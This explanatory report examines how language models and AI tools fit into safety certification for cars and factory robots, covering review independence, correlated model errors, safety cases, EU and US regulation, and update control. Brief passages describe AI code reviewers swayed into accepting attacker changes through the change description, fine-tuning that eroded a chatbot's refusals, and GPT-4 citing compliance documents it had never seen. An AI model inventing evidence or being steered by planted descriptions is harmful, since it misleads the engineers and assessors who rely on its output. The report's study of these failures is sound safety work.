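The assistant's design is more useful than these scores. The assistant has separate commands for generating, editing and verifying code, and developers can run the verify command on any code at any time. The reasoning is that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". Nine developers used the assistant on production projects for two weeks and reported using the verify command most, including on code they had written themselves.

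### Splitting the work into checkable steps

Requirements change throughout a project, and a supplier may receive a new version of a customer's document that runs to hundreds of pages. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), whose team includes engineers from the car-parts supplier DENSO, used language models to find the changes. When they first gave a model the whole task at once, it overlooked changes and ignored some instructions. Larger models made fewer mistakes but did not solve the problem.

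They then divided the task so that, for each section of the new document, one model call writes a summary, another finds the matching sections in the old document, and a third lists the differences and quotes the evidence. Conventional programs handle everything else. Because customer documents are confidential, the researchers tested the matching step on two public versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for development processes. They compared the results with an answer key that engineers had revised.

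Working section by section clearly beat the single prompt. Combining the matches from three different models raised recall to 0.79. The researchers then added a conventional check, which was that a new section should share more distinctive words with its matched old section than with randomly chosen old ones. Discarding matches that often failed this comparison raised precision to 0.87 and lowered recall slightly.

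A recall of 0.79 means that the models missed about a fifth of the matching sections. If one of those sections contains a changed braking requirement, an engineer may never see the change. The figures also cover only the matching step, not the list of differences that engineers would work from. The method can help people review a document faster, but they cannot yet rely on it to decide which sections to skip.

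Cheng and colleagues applied the same approach to design models, the formal diagrams that describe how a car's parts connect. A language model makes one small change at a time, and conventional software checks each change. In some runs, the design passed the checks, but the language model then replaced a double colon with a full stop while writing out the final file, which made the file unusable. The researchers now save the last version that passed and return to it if the final file fails. This works well for errors that a program can recognise, but a valid diagram that connects the wrong sensor to the brakes would need a different check.

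### NVIDIA's reviewers for DriveOS

NVIDIA uses language models to review work rather than produce it. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (June 2026), NVIDIA engineers Di Miscio and Saracino presented an AI tool that reviews the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for car computers. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down. It cannot edit them, and an engineer decides what to do about each finding.

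The search for contradictions is automated because a set of 7,000 requirements contains about 24.5 million pairs to compare. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that reviewing them manually would take tens of thousands of working days.

The paper divides the tool into eight processing phases: five are conventional software, two are mixed and one consists mainly of language model calls. For each phase, it lists what could go wrong and who or what would notice. It rates the tool's impact as TI2 because the tool can mask an error by failing to report it. It claims TD1 for error detection, on the grounds that the design, the rules for using the tool and later development steps would prevent or catch the tool's errors. The expected result is tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. The paper also says that nobody may use the tool as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

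This classification depends on how carefully engineers review the requirements. An error the tool misses does little harm if they review as carefully as before, but it can reach the car if they check less because the tool found nothing. Di Miscio and Saracino acknowledge this risk, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's result without enough checking.

They also prefer false alarms to missed errors. Suppose 100 of 7,000 requirements are faulty, and the tool flags 95 of them along with 10% of the sound ones. Engineers would receive 785 alarms, of which only about one in eight would be real, and after a few weeks they might dismiss alarms too quickly. The presentation gives no measured rates for missed errors or false alarms, so an outsider cannot judge whether the tool should be rated TD1. Even so, starting with review is sensible, because the tool adds no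 errors to the requirements. The next section considers whether such a reviewer could also count as independent.

### Is every automated step a loss of control?

Bucaioni and colleagues would treat each automated step as a potential loss of control "unless correctness can be formally justified". Compilers are a counterexample, because carmakers use unproven ones despite their bugs, and hardly anyone says that carmakers have lost control of their software. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 unknown bugs by feeding random programs to C compilers, including some widely used ones. Every compiler they tested had at some point silently turned a correct program into wrong machine code. In CompCert, which has a mathematically proven core, the errors were confined to the unproven parts.

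Engineers keep control in other ways. A C program that follows the language's rules has a defined meaning, so its translation is either right or wrong. The same compiler version with the same settings gives the same output. Many companies use that version and report errors, which vendors publish. Engineers also test the translated program on the real hardware, which can expose mistakes by the compiler as well as the programmer.

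Hardware tests work just as well for code from a language model, and engineers can make the model's output repeatable by fixing its version and settings. The main difference is that the input can be ambiguous. "The brakes act within half a second" can mean that they start to act or that they reach full force in that time. Engineers can remove the ambiguity by writing the requirement as a formula and proving that the generated code satisfies it. Such a proof would show that the brakes receive their command in time, but not that half a second is short enough to save a pedestrian, so somebody still has to take responsibility for that limit.

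Some steps in safety engineering have no formal definition of correctness. For example, nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, whether a model or engineers wrote it. A strict requirement for such proof would therefore rule out established practice as well.

ISO 26262 contains a more defensible version, in which a step is out of control if no check outside it would reveal its errors. This criterion requires less than proof but is still demanding. It permits generated brake code if there is a strong test stage, but it doesn't permit a model to assign automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) while an engineer only glances at the results. Bucaioni and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that people overtrust generated work, because people perform many of the outside checks.

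### Reviewers with twice the work

An experiment at Stanford University provides some direct evidence of overtrust. Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh gave some programmers an AI assistant for security-related tasks. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was an early one, and the participants were writing code, not reviewing it.

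Reviewers also need time. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review) at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this was due to AI. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted AI tools, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and arrived at a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase.

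The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

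The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. With twice as many changes, each about 1.7 times as long, each reviewer would have roughly 3.5 times as many lines to review. If their review hours stayed the same, they would have less than a third as much time for each line as before.

Developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than the total number of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. An approval without a comment can also mean the code was fine. But He and colleagues had no data on defects or incidents, and the company sells customer-service software, where errors found after release rarely injure anyone.

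Other studies give less uniform evidence on whether people review AI-written code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

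According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of AI-written changes merged without review has been falling, and most projects review nearly everything. Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip by perceived risk. They left 69% of AI-written tests unreviewed, compared with 25% of AI-written bug fixes. Reviewing fewer tests may be reasonable for ordinary software, but in a car project the tests justify the code generator's TD1 rating, so an unreviewed test weakens the argument for all the code it covers.

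AI reviewers can do part of the review work, but they have weaknesses. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the description of a change swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the review system got a change accepted in every case tested.

A safety standard can require a person to review every change, but a signature does not show how carefully that person looked. A carmaker can limit generated changes to the number its reviewers have time to check. Five reviewers with ten hours a week each, at half an hour per change, can check 100 changes a week, so if a model generates 200, the other 100 should wait. The carmaker can also measure reviewers' attention by hiding known errors in the changes and removing them after the review. If reviewers find 12 out of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%, which is too low to justify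 TD1 by human review alone.

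## Independent verification and outside assessment

A careful reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a fault if they share the author's misunderstanding. If both wrongly believe that "within half a second" refers to the start of braking, the reviewer will approve the mistake. A reviewer may also notice a fault and keep quiet, because the car goes on sale next week and the same manager decides both people's pay. Safety standards require checkers to be independent of authors to protect against both shared mistakes and shared interests.

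### Grades of independence

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that makes an objective evaluation possible. In verification, this means that somebody other than the developer of an item checks it. The standard sets objectives for each software level and marks those that need an independent check:

| Software level | Objectives | With independence |
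|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

ISO 26262 has four grades for the review of safety documents:

| Grade | Who reviews the document |
|---|---|
| I0 | A review is only recommended, but if it takes place, the reviewer is not the author |
| I1 | Somebody other than the author must review it |
| I2 | The reviewer must come from outside the author's team and report to a different direct superior |
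| I3 | The reviewer must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The required grade of independence depends on the document and the ASIL. The final functional safety assessment needs I3 at ASIL D and I2 at ASIL C. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 in every case, since a mistake there could lower the ASIL of everything that follows.

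Even I3, the highest level of independence in ISO 26262, does not require an outside company, so a carmaker's own safety department can qualify as the assessor, whereas IEC 61508 requires an independent organisation at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level.

ISO 26262 bases these grades on the organisation chart, so they guard against conflicts of interest better than against shared mistakes. Suppose an engineer drafts brake code with a language model, and a reviewer in another department asks the same model to look for errors. The review satisfies I3, even though the model may miss errors it introduced.

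### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each misses 10% of faults, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
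| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 55% of the faults that the first missed. An independent second reviewer who missed 55% of all faults would be just as useful. A carmaker can therefore gain more by adding a mediocre reviewer who misses different faults than by adding a second excellent one who misses the same faults as the first.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

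John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic evidence on shared mistakes in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before running on a million random inputs.

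Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed. Many of the programmers had made different mistakes, but in the same difficult parts of the problem.

The counts imply that a majority vote among three versions would still have failed about 19 times less often than a single version, though the factor would have been over 600 if failures had been independent. The programmers were students and the program was small, but an experiment with 20 versions from four universities, published in 1991, also found more joint failures than independent failures would produce.

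### Can a second language model be an independent checker?

The students in 1986 shared a specification and some training. Language models share far more, because their developers train them on much of the same internet text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one public test collection, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, and among larger and more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A carmaker that uses two strong models to check each other may therefore find that both miss the same errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI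 Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favoured models that resembled them.

The 60% measures how often models agree when both are wrong, so it is not the ρ in the formula above. A reviewer who misses a fault can be wrong in only one way, by not reporting it, so two reviewers who miss the same fault always agree. The 60% also comes from exam questions, which differ from faults in brake code. Carmakers can measure the correlation for their own work by planting known faults. If two models each miss 20 of 200 planted faults, and 11 of those are missed by both, the correlation is 0.5. That result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

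The standards do not rule out an automated checker. DO-178C allows a tool to replace an independent person if its check is equivalent to a human one, but nobody has shown this for language models in general. The independence grades in ISO 26262 refer to people and whom they report to, so a model cannot hold one. A reviewer with the right grade can use a model but remains responsible for the result. NVIDIA's AI reviewer for DriveOS therefore assists the engineers who receive its findings but does not replace an independent review.

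The people who run a model to review a design have a financial interest in the result, even though the model does not. Suppose the model detects a certain fault in 90% of runs. If the design team may repeat the review until a report comes back clean, it has a 41% chance of getting a report that misses the fault within five runs. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally rerun checks after small changes. Someone outside the team should therefore run the review, choose the prompt and keep every report.

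Checks that work differently from a language model provide more independence than a second model does. A static analyser applies the rules of the programming language, and a brake test measures what the car does. Both can miss faults, but there is little reason to expect them to miss the same ones as a language model.

### Language models that write safety cases

Independence matters even more for the safety case, which no test bench can check. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could write one, using two published safety cases as reference answers. One covers an X-ray machine similar to an airport body scanner, and the other covers a machine-learning component that uses tyre noise to determine whether a road is dry. They varied whether the prompt described the system and whether it explained the rules of GSN, the tree notation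 for safety cases. They ran each variant four times for each system, and three of the researchers rated the resulting 32 safety cases.

| Measure | Tyre noise | X-ray machine |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the published case (1 = totally correct, 5 = incorrect) | 3.0 | 3.38 |
| Reasonableness (1 = totally reasonable, 5 = unreasonable) | 2.69 | 2.31 |
| Similarity of the text (−1 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

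For the tyre-noise component, the match improved from 3.5 to 2.5 when the prompt contained both the description and the rules. For the X-ray machine, it stayed at 3.5. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that human experts are still needed, because GPT-4's safety cases are at best 80% to 90% correct. Even that estimate looks generous, since it is close to the text similarity scores, which measure whether two texts use similar language. A safety case claiming that a timer does not work would score almost the same as one claiming that it does.

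In one run, GPT-4 added a goal that the X-ray machine complies with all relevant standards, and listed "Compliance certification documents" as evidence. The researchers counted this as a valid addition. It is reasonable as an outline, but GPT-4 had seen no such documents. In a real safety case, every piece of evidence has to exist, and an assessor who reads only the tree of goals and evidence cannot tell whether the documents it lists do.

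Current models probably write better-organised arguments than GPT-4, which would make the problem worse for assessors, who may have taken a well-organised safety case as a sign of careful engineering. Assessors should ask for the original record behind each piece of evidence and the name of the person who produced it, and should draw no conclusion from the quality of the writing.

Language models are better suited to finding flaws in a safety case than to showing that it is sound. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter, Lutz and Cohen asked a model to find defeaters (reasons why a claim might be false) in existing safety cases for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and for small drones. The model found defeaters that experts had already identified and proposed plausible new ones. Checking an objection may reveal a hazard, and an engineer loses only a few minutes if the objection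 is bad. But a model's failure to find more objections is not evidence that the argument is sound, especially if the same model helped to write it.

### Outside assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation

Some laws require a check by an organisation independent of the maker. The main law for factory robots in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

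Most makers will continue to assess their own machines. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) explain how the two parts differ:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | A notified body, always |
| Annex I, Part B | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
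| Other machinery | The maker |

Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised in support of a law. If a manufacturer follows them, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

Part A has six categories, according to a European Parliament summary. Four cover machinery with familiar hazards, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The fifth covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the sixth covers machinery that contains such systems. A manufacturer that holds a certificate under the old directive can keep it until it expires. If the new AI requirements apply to its product, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone.

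### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Suppose the maker of the imagined robot replaces its laser scanner with a neural network that recognises people and triggers the protective stop. The maker trains the network and freezes its parameters before shipping it. People disagree about whether the network is "self-evolving".

On the narrow reading, a trained model whose behaviour no longer changes is not self-evolving. The wording supports this reading, because if every trained model were self-evolving, the legislators could have written only "using machine learning approaches". The drafting history also supports it. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered "software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems", and the legislators replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour.

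Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, describes a broader reading, in which the evolution happens during training and its effects appear in operation. On this reading, the unpredictability that worries regulators is the same whether or not the model keeps learning. A consultancy's blog has no legal weight, but the argument has some merit. Hardly any manufacturer would let a safety function keep learning while it operates around workers, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows learning in operation only where the AI cannot affect the safety function. The narrow reading, which covers only systems that keep learning in operation, would therefore leave the category almost empty. It would also require a notified body to assess a small filter that adjusts one threshold, but not a frozen network with billions of parameters.

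The narrow reading is closer to the text than the broad one but fits its purpose less well. Official guidance may not settle which reading is correct. A working group is drafting a guide to the regulation with a part on AI, but the Commission told its expert group that the guide will not be binding.

The dispute may make little difference to the person detector at first. Part B includes protective devices that detect people, so even on the narrow reading the maker could avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover the AI. According to the expert group's minutes, guidance on AI is still pending. The two readings will lead to different results once harmonised standards cover the AI, or for a safety function listed in neither part.

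In the robot's original design, a conventional scanner protects people, so the maker can assess the whole machine itself and no outside expert has to examine the VLA. This is reasonable only if the scanner can prevent every serious injury.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places separate duties on providers of high-risk AI, such as managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping logs and enabling human oversight. How these duties apply to a product depends on where the Act lists the law that covers it. The duties apply directly to products covered by laws in Section A of the list. For products covered by Section B, including cars and aircraft, each sector's own rules must incorporate the requirements.

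The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026. In the preamble, the Parliament and the Council explain that applying both the AI Act and machinery law to one machine could lead to overlaps, that the machinery sector has its own character, and that the rules needed simplifying. EUROGIP adds that manufacturers should no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the machine. The title of the Commission's original proposal mentions only the AI Act and the aviation regulation, so the change for machinery seems to have come later.

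The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which requires the delegated acts to apply by 2 August 2028 and to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers may use those developed for the AI Act.

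In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change and attributes it to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. The article describes a forklift whose AI-based emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The confederation fears a two-year gap without binding rules. It adds that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

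The move to Section B explains less of the gap than the article suggests. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for all AI in products to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, so machinery makers would have had to wait even in Section A. The main effect of the move is to make the start date less certain. In Section A the duties would have started automatically on that date, but now they depend on the Commission finishing its work on time and on neither the Parliament nor the Council objecting.

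The unions also worry about the definition of a "safety component". Under the new version, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose. Systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience do not qualify. The forklift's emergency brake is meant to prevent injuries, so it should still count. A maker might market a similar function as driver assistance, but the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people.

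The Social Europe article explains that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party conformity assessment. The dispute over frozen models therefore affects both whether a notified body examines the component and whether the future AI requirements apply to it.

*AI Omnibus deal*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, raises a different objection, that machinery law deals with physical safety but AI in machines can also set the pace of work, distribute tasks and monitor workers. EDRi also criticised the lack of a proper impact assessment and called on the Parliament to reject the deal. The AI Act partly addresses the concern about workers, since it still treats systems that monitor or evaluate them as high-risk in their own right. But the list of rules to be carried over omits employers' duty to tell workers and their representatives before introducing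 high-risk AI. The Machinery Regulation applies mainly to makers and sellers, so it is not an obvious place for that duty.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own cars to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards mostly assume a human driver. They cover brakes, lights and airbags but not how well software drives, so a company's certification of a driverless car covers almost nothing about its driving. Some states, such as California, require permits for driverless cars.

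Federal officials look more closely at cars without pedals or a steering wheel, because these cannot meet some of the standards and need an exemption. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced such an exemption for the robotaxi company Zoox in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, with special oversight. The agency is also removing requirements that only make sense for human drivers, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. Without them, it would have one less occasion to examine a driverless car before the car carries paying passengers.

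The planned performance standards are meant to fill the gap. NHTSA had already asked for comments on its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* in 2020. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, now wants to define "behavioral competencies", each with its own test, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A consortium with $5 million in funding will collect data for the standards over three years, a period that will probably end after that deadline.

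The work is at an early stage. The transport department's strategy of 3 September creates no binding duties. On 5 November, Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) still described the first formal request for comments as forthcoming. An October proposal covers lamps on automated vehicles, and NHTSA has scheduled a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

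American law requires safety standards to be objective. Morrison wants each maker to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Under the UN rules, by contrast, an authority has to judge a safety case. An objective test is much better for independent verification, because anyone with the car and a track can repeat it without trusting the maker's argument.

The disadvantage of a fixed test is that the maker knows it in advance. If the standard requires a car to stop for a child-sized dummy that steps out from behind a white van 15 metres ahead, a maker can train a VLA on exactly that scene, and the model may still fail with a red lorry at 12 metres. NHTSA could instead publish a range of distances, vehicles and clothing and draw each test from it at random. But a maker could no longer be certain of passing, because its own tests can't cover every combination.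 By the rule of three, 300 random tests without a failure would only show with 95% confidence that the car fails in less than 1% of them. NHTSA will have to accept that makers are less certain of passing if it wants to find out how a learned model drives.

Streetsblog USA published an opinion piece in November that also calls for tests of exceptional situations, such as a police officer whose signals contradict the traffic light. The maker would have to show what the car does when its software can no longer interpret the scene, and what a remote helper may tell it to do. In a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems, which would bring the United States closer to the UN rules. He also asked for a federal pilot programme that overrides state laws. If Congress approved the programme before the performance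 standards exist, participating cars could lose the state checks with no federal test to replace them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation requires outside approval, which American car regulation does not, but that approval failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

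The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, has too few specialists to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the work. Boeing paid its employees while they did this work for the FAA.

A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee on the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX described a 2012 Boeing simulator test of the flight-control software MCAS. When MCAS activated wrongly, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities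 found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked.

Shared interests explain much of this, but not all. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, and FAA guidance allowed such assumptions. An FAA engineer with no connection to Boeing might have accepted the same figure. Without the conflict of interest, the FAA would have been more likely to learn of the ten-second test, which contradicted the assumption.

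In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the authorised employees individually and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. The shortage of specialists is harder to fix by law. It is likely to be worse for VLAs, because most people who understand these models well work for the companies that build them. A regulator or notified body without such experts will be tempted to rely on the maker's explanations.

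Notified bodies are separate companies, but the manufacturer chooses and pays them, and they depend on what the manufacturer shows them. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited the French company PIP for years while PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this during the audits.

An assessor depends less on the maker if it collects some of the evidence itself. For the imagined car, it could film a few hundred street scenes that the maker has never seen, use the car's own computer to run the exact software version that will ship, and compare the failure rate with the one in the safety case. The assessor would need to keep the scenes secret until the test is over, but it would not need to understand the VLA's parameters.

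## Updates, monitoring and recalls

An assessor's test results apply only to the software version tested. A robotaxi company may replace that version within weeks, and a factory may want to teach its robot a new task at any time. Certification therefore needs a way to decide how much of the old evidence still applies after a change.

### Change control for conventional software

Under ISO 26262, an engineer who wants to change a safety-related product submits a written request with the reason and an exact description. Other engineers then carry out an impact analysis, following the links between requirements, code and tests to find everything the change could affect. Authorized people accept or reject the request. After the change, the engineers repeat the affected tests and update the safety case.

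Suppose a developer shortens the time the brake controller waits for a steady signal. Traceability links connect this change to the requirement that the brakes reach full force within half a second, the test of that requirement, and the brake lights, which use the same signal. Engineers repeat that test and retest the brake lights. The route planner doesn't use the signal and its code hasn't changed, so its old test results remain valid.

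IEC 61508 recommends more retesting at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). It highly recommends retesting the changed module at every level, retesting other modules affected by the change from SIL 2 upwards, and revalidating the complete system from SIL 3 upwards.

If an update affects what a European authority approved, the carmaker has to apply for an extension of the type approval or a new approval.

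### Why fine-tuning defeats the impact analysis

Developers usually teach a finished model something new by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, keeps each original table of weights W and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, a typical setting, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. An engineer could easily list these numbers, but the list would not show which behaviour the update affects. The update changes the layer's output for an input x by BAx, which is certain to be zero only if x satisfies 16 equations exactly. Practically no camera image will do so. Training a robot to open cabinets therefore also changes its calculations when a forklift crosses its path.

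Most of these changes are tiny and many do no harm, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this for chatbots in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a public collection of ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful test requests that it obeyed rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. An engineer doing an impact analysis of a fine-tuned VLA would have to conclude that the update may affect everything, so the analysis wouldn't reduce the retesting.

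Low-rank adaptation also offers a partial remedy, because the developer can keep B and A loaded only while the robot performs the new skill. For all other skills, the robot uses exactly the weights the developer already tested. The developer still has to show that the software loads the right tables at the right time, and this approach doesn't help with an update meant to improve every skill at once.

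### A new skill for the factory robot

Suppose the maker of the imagined robot fine-tunes its VLA to open a parts cabinet and take out a loaded tray. How much of the robot's safety the maker has to demonstrate again depends mainly on whether a separate scanner protects people.

| | With a separate scanner and protective stop | If the VLA itself must avoid people |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Measure it again with a loaded tray | Measure it again with a loaded tray |
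| Detecting people | Check that the tray and the open door don't block the scanner's view | Test it again for the new skill and all old ones |
| Old skills | Check that they still work and don't trigger the stop more often | Show that none of them has become dangerous |
| New hazards | Assess trapped fingers and falling trays | Assess trapped fingers and falling trays |

Even with the scanner, the update requires some safety work. If the heavier load increases the robot's stopping time from 0.43 to 0.6 seconds, the separation distance in the earlier example grows from about 1.5 to 1.9 metres. The maker then has to change the scanner's settings or make the robot drive more slowly with a tray. The measurements needed are routine, and a small team could finish them in days.

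Without the scanner, the maker might test 20 old skills in 50 scenes each. As in the earlier calculation for the car, showing that fewer than 1% of runs in each scene endanger a person would take about 300,000 runs. At one minute per run, ten robots would have to run continuously for three weeks. The maker would have to repeat this after every update. Even then, a 1% failure rate would be far too high for a robot that works beside people.

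### Regression suites and staged release

Developers of learned models commonly run a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, on every new version. A developer who compares only the total number of failures can miss new faults. Suppose a suite has 10,000 driving scenes, of which the old version fails 100 and the new one fails 90. If the new version passes 40 scenes that the old version failed, it must also fail 30 that the old version passed.

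A test suite can also miss a fault. If a new fault affects one in 10,000 scenes in real traffic, a suite of 10,000 randomly chosen scenes has a 37% chance of containing no affected scenes. Suites become less informative over time because developers keep the versions that do well on them. An assessor can counter this by regularly adding scenes the developer has not seen and running both the old and the new version on them.

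In a staged release, the company installs an update in a few vehicles first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a new fault can hurt, and the company can quickly return to the old version. The first stage is better at revealing frequent faults than rare ones. If the update makes a car brake needlessly every hour, the company will notice on the first day, but if the fault appears only at an unusual road closure, a few dozen cars may not encounter one for months.

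### Agreeing on changes in advance

The maker and the authority can also agree beforehand on changes that won't need a new approval. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical software that uses AI. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale.

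Such a plan suits software that looks for one disease in X-ray images. Doctors can label a thousand new images, and the maker can count the errors before and after the update. For the imagined car, a plan might allow retraining to improve the recognition of roadworks. The maker could easily measure that improvement, but the plan would also have to limit how retraining changes the car's behaviour everywhere else. It would depend on a regression suite for this, and would miss changes in situations the suite doesn't test.

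If the robot has a guard, a better plan is possible in which the authority could allow any change to the VLA as long as the scanner, speed limits and permitted loads stay the same and the protective stop doesn't activate more often than before. An assessor can check these conditions without examining the model.

### Safety cases that follow the fleet

A safety case describes a machine as its makers understood it when they wrote the case. To keep the case current, engineers can track each important claim with a live indicator, as UL 4600 requires through its safety performance indicators. Some people call the result a living safety case.

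Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars enter closed freeway lanes less than once per million freeway miles. If they do so three times in the first 500,000 miles, the claim is probably false, since a fleet with exactly the claimed rate would have three or more entries only about 1.4% of the time. The company should decide before the release how it will respond to such a result, for instance by taking all cars off the freeway until engineers find the cause. Otherwise, managers will have to decide under pressure, with each idle day costing money.

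The company also has to count how often its cars enter closed lanes, which is difficult because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane will not record that it drove into one. The indicator therefore needs information from outside the driving software, such as police reports or a comparison of the cars' positions with the road authority's list of closures. The reports on vehicles in service that the new UN rules require also need outside information.

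### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156, which entered into force in 2021, governs software updates for ordinary cars in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. The carmaker needs a software update management system, which an authority certifies for up to three years. The carmaker must record which software each vehicle runs, check that an update is compatible with the vehicle, and assess whether it affects safety or anything an authority has approved. If an installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

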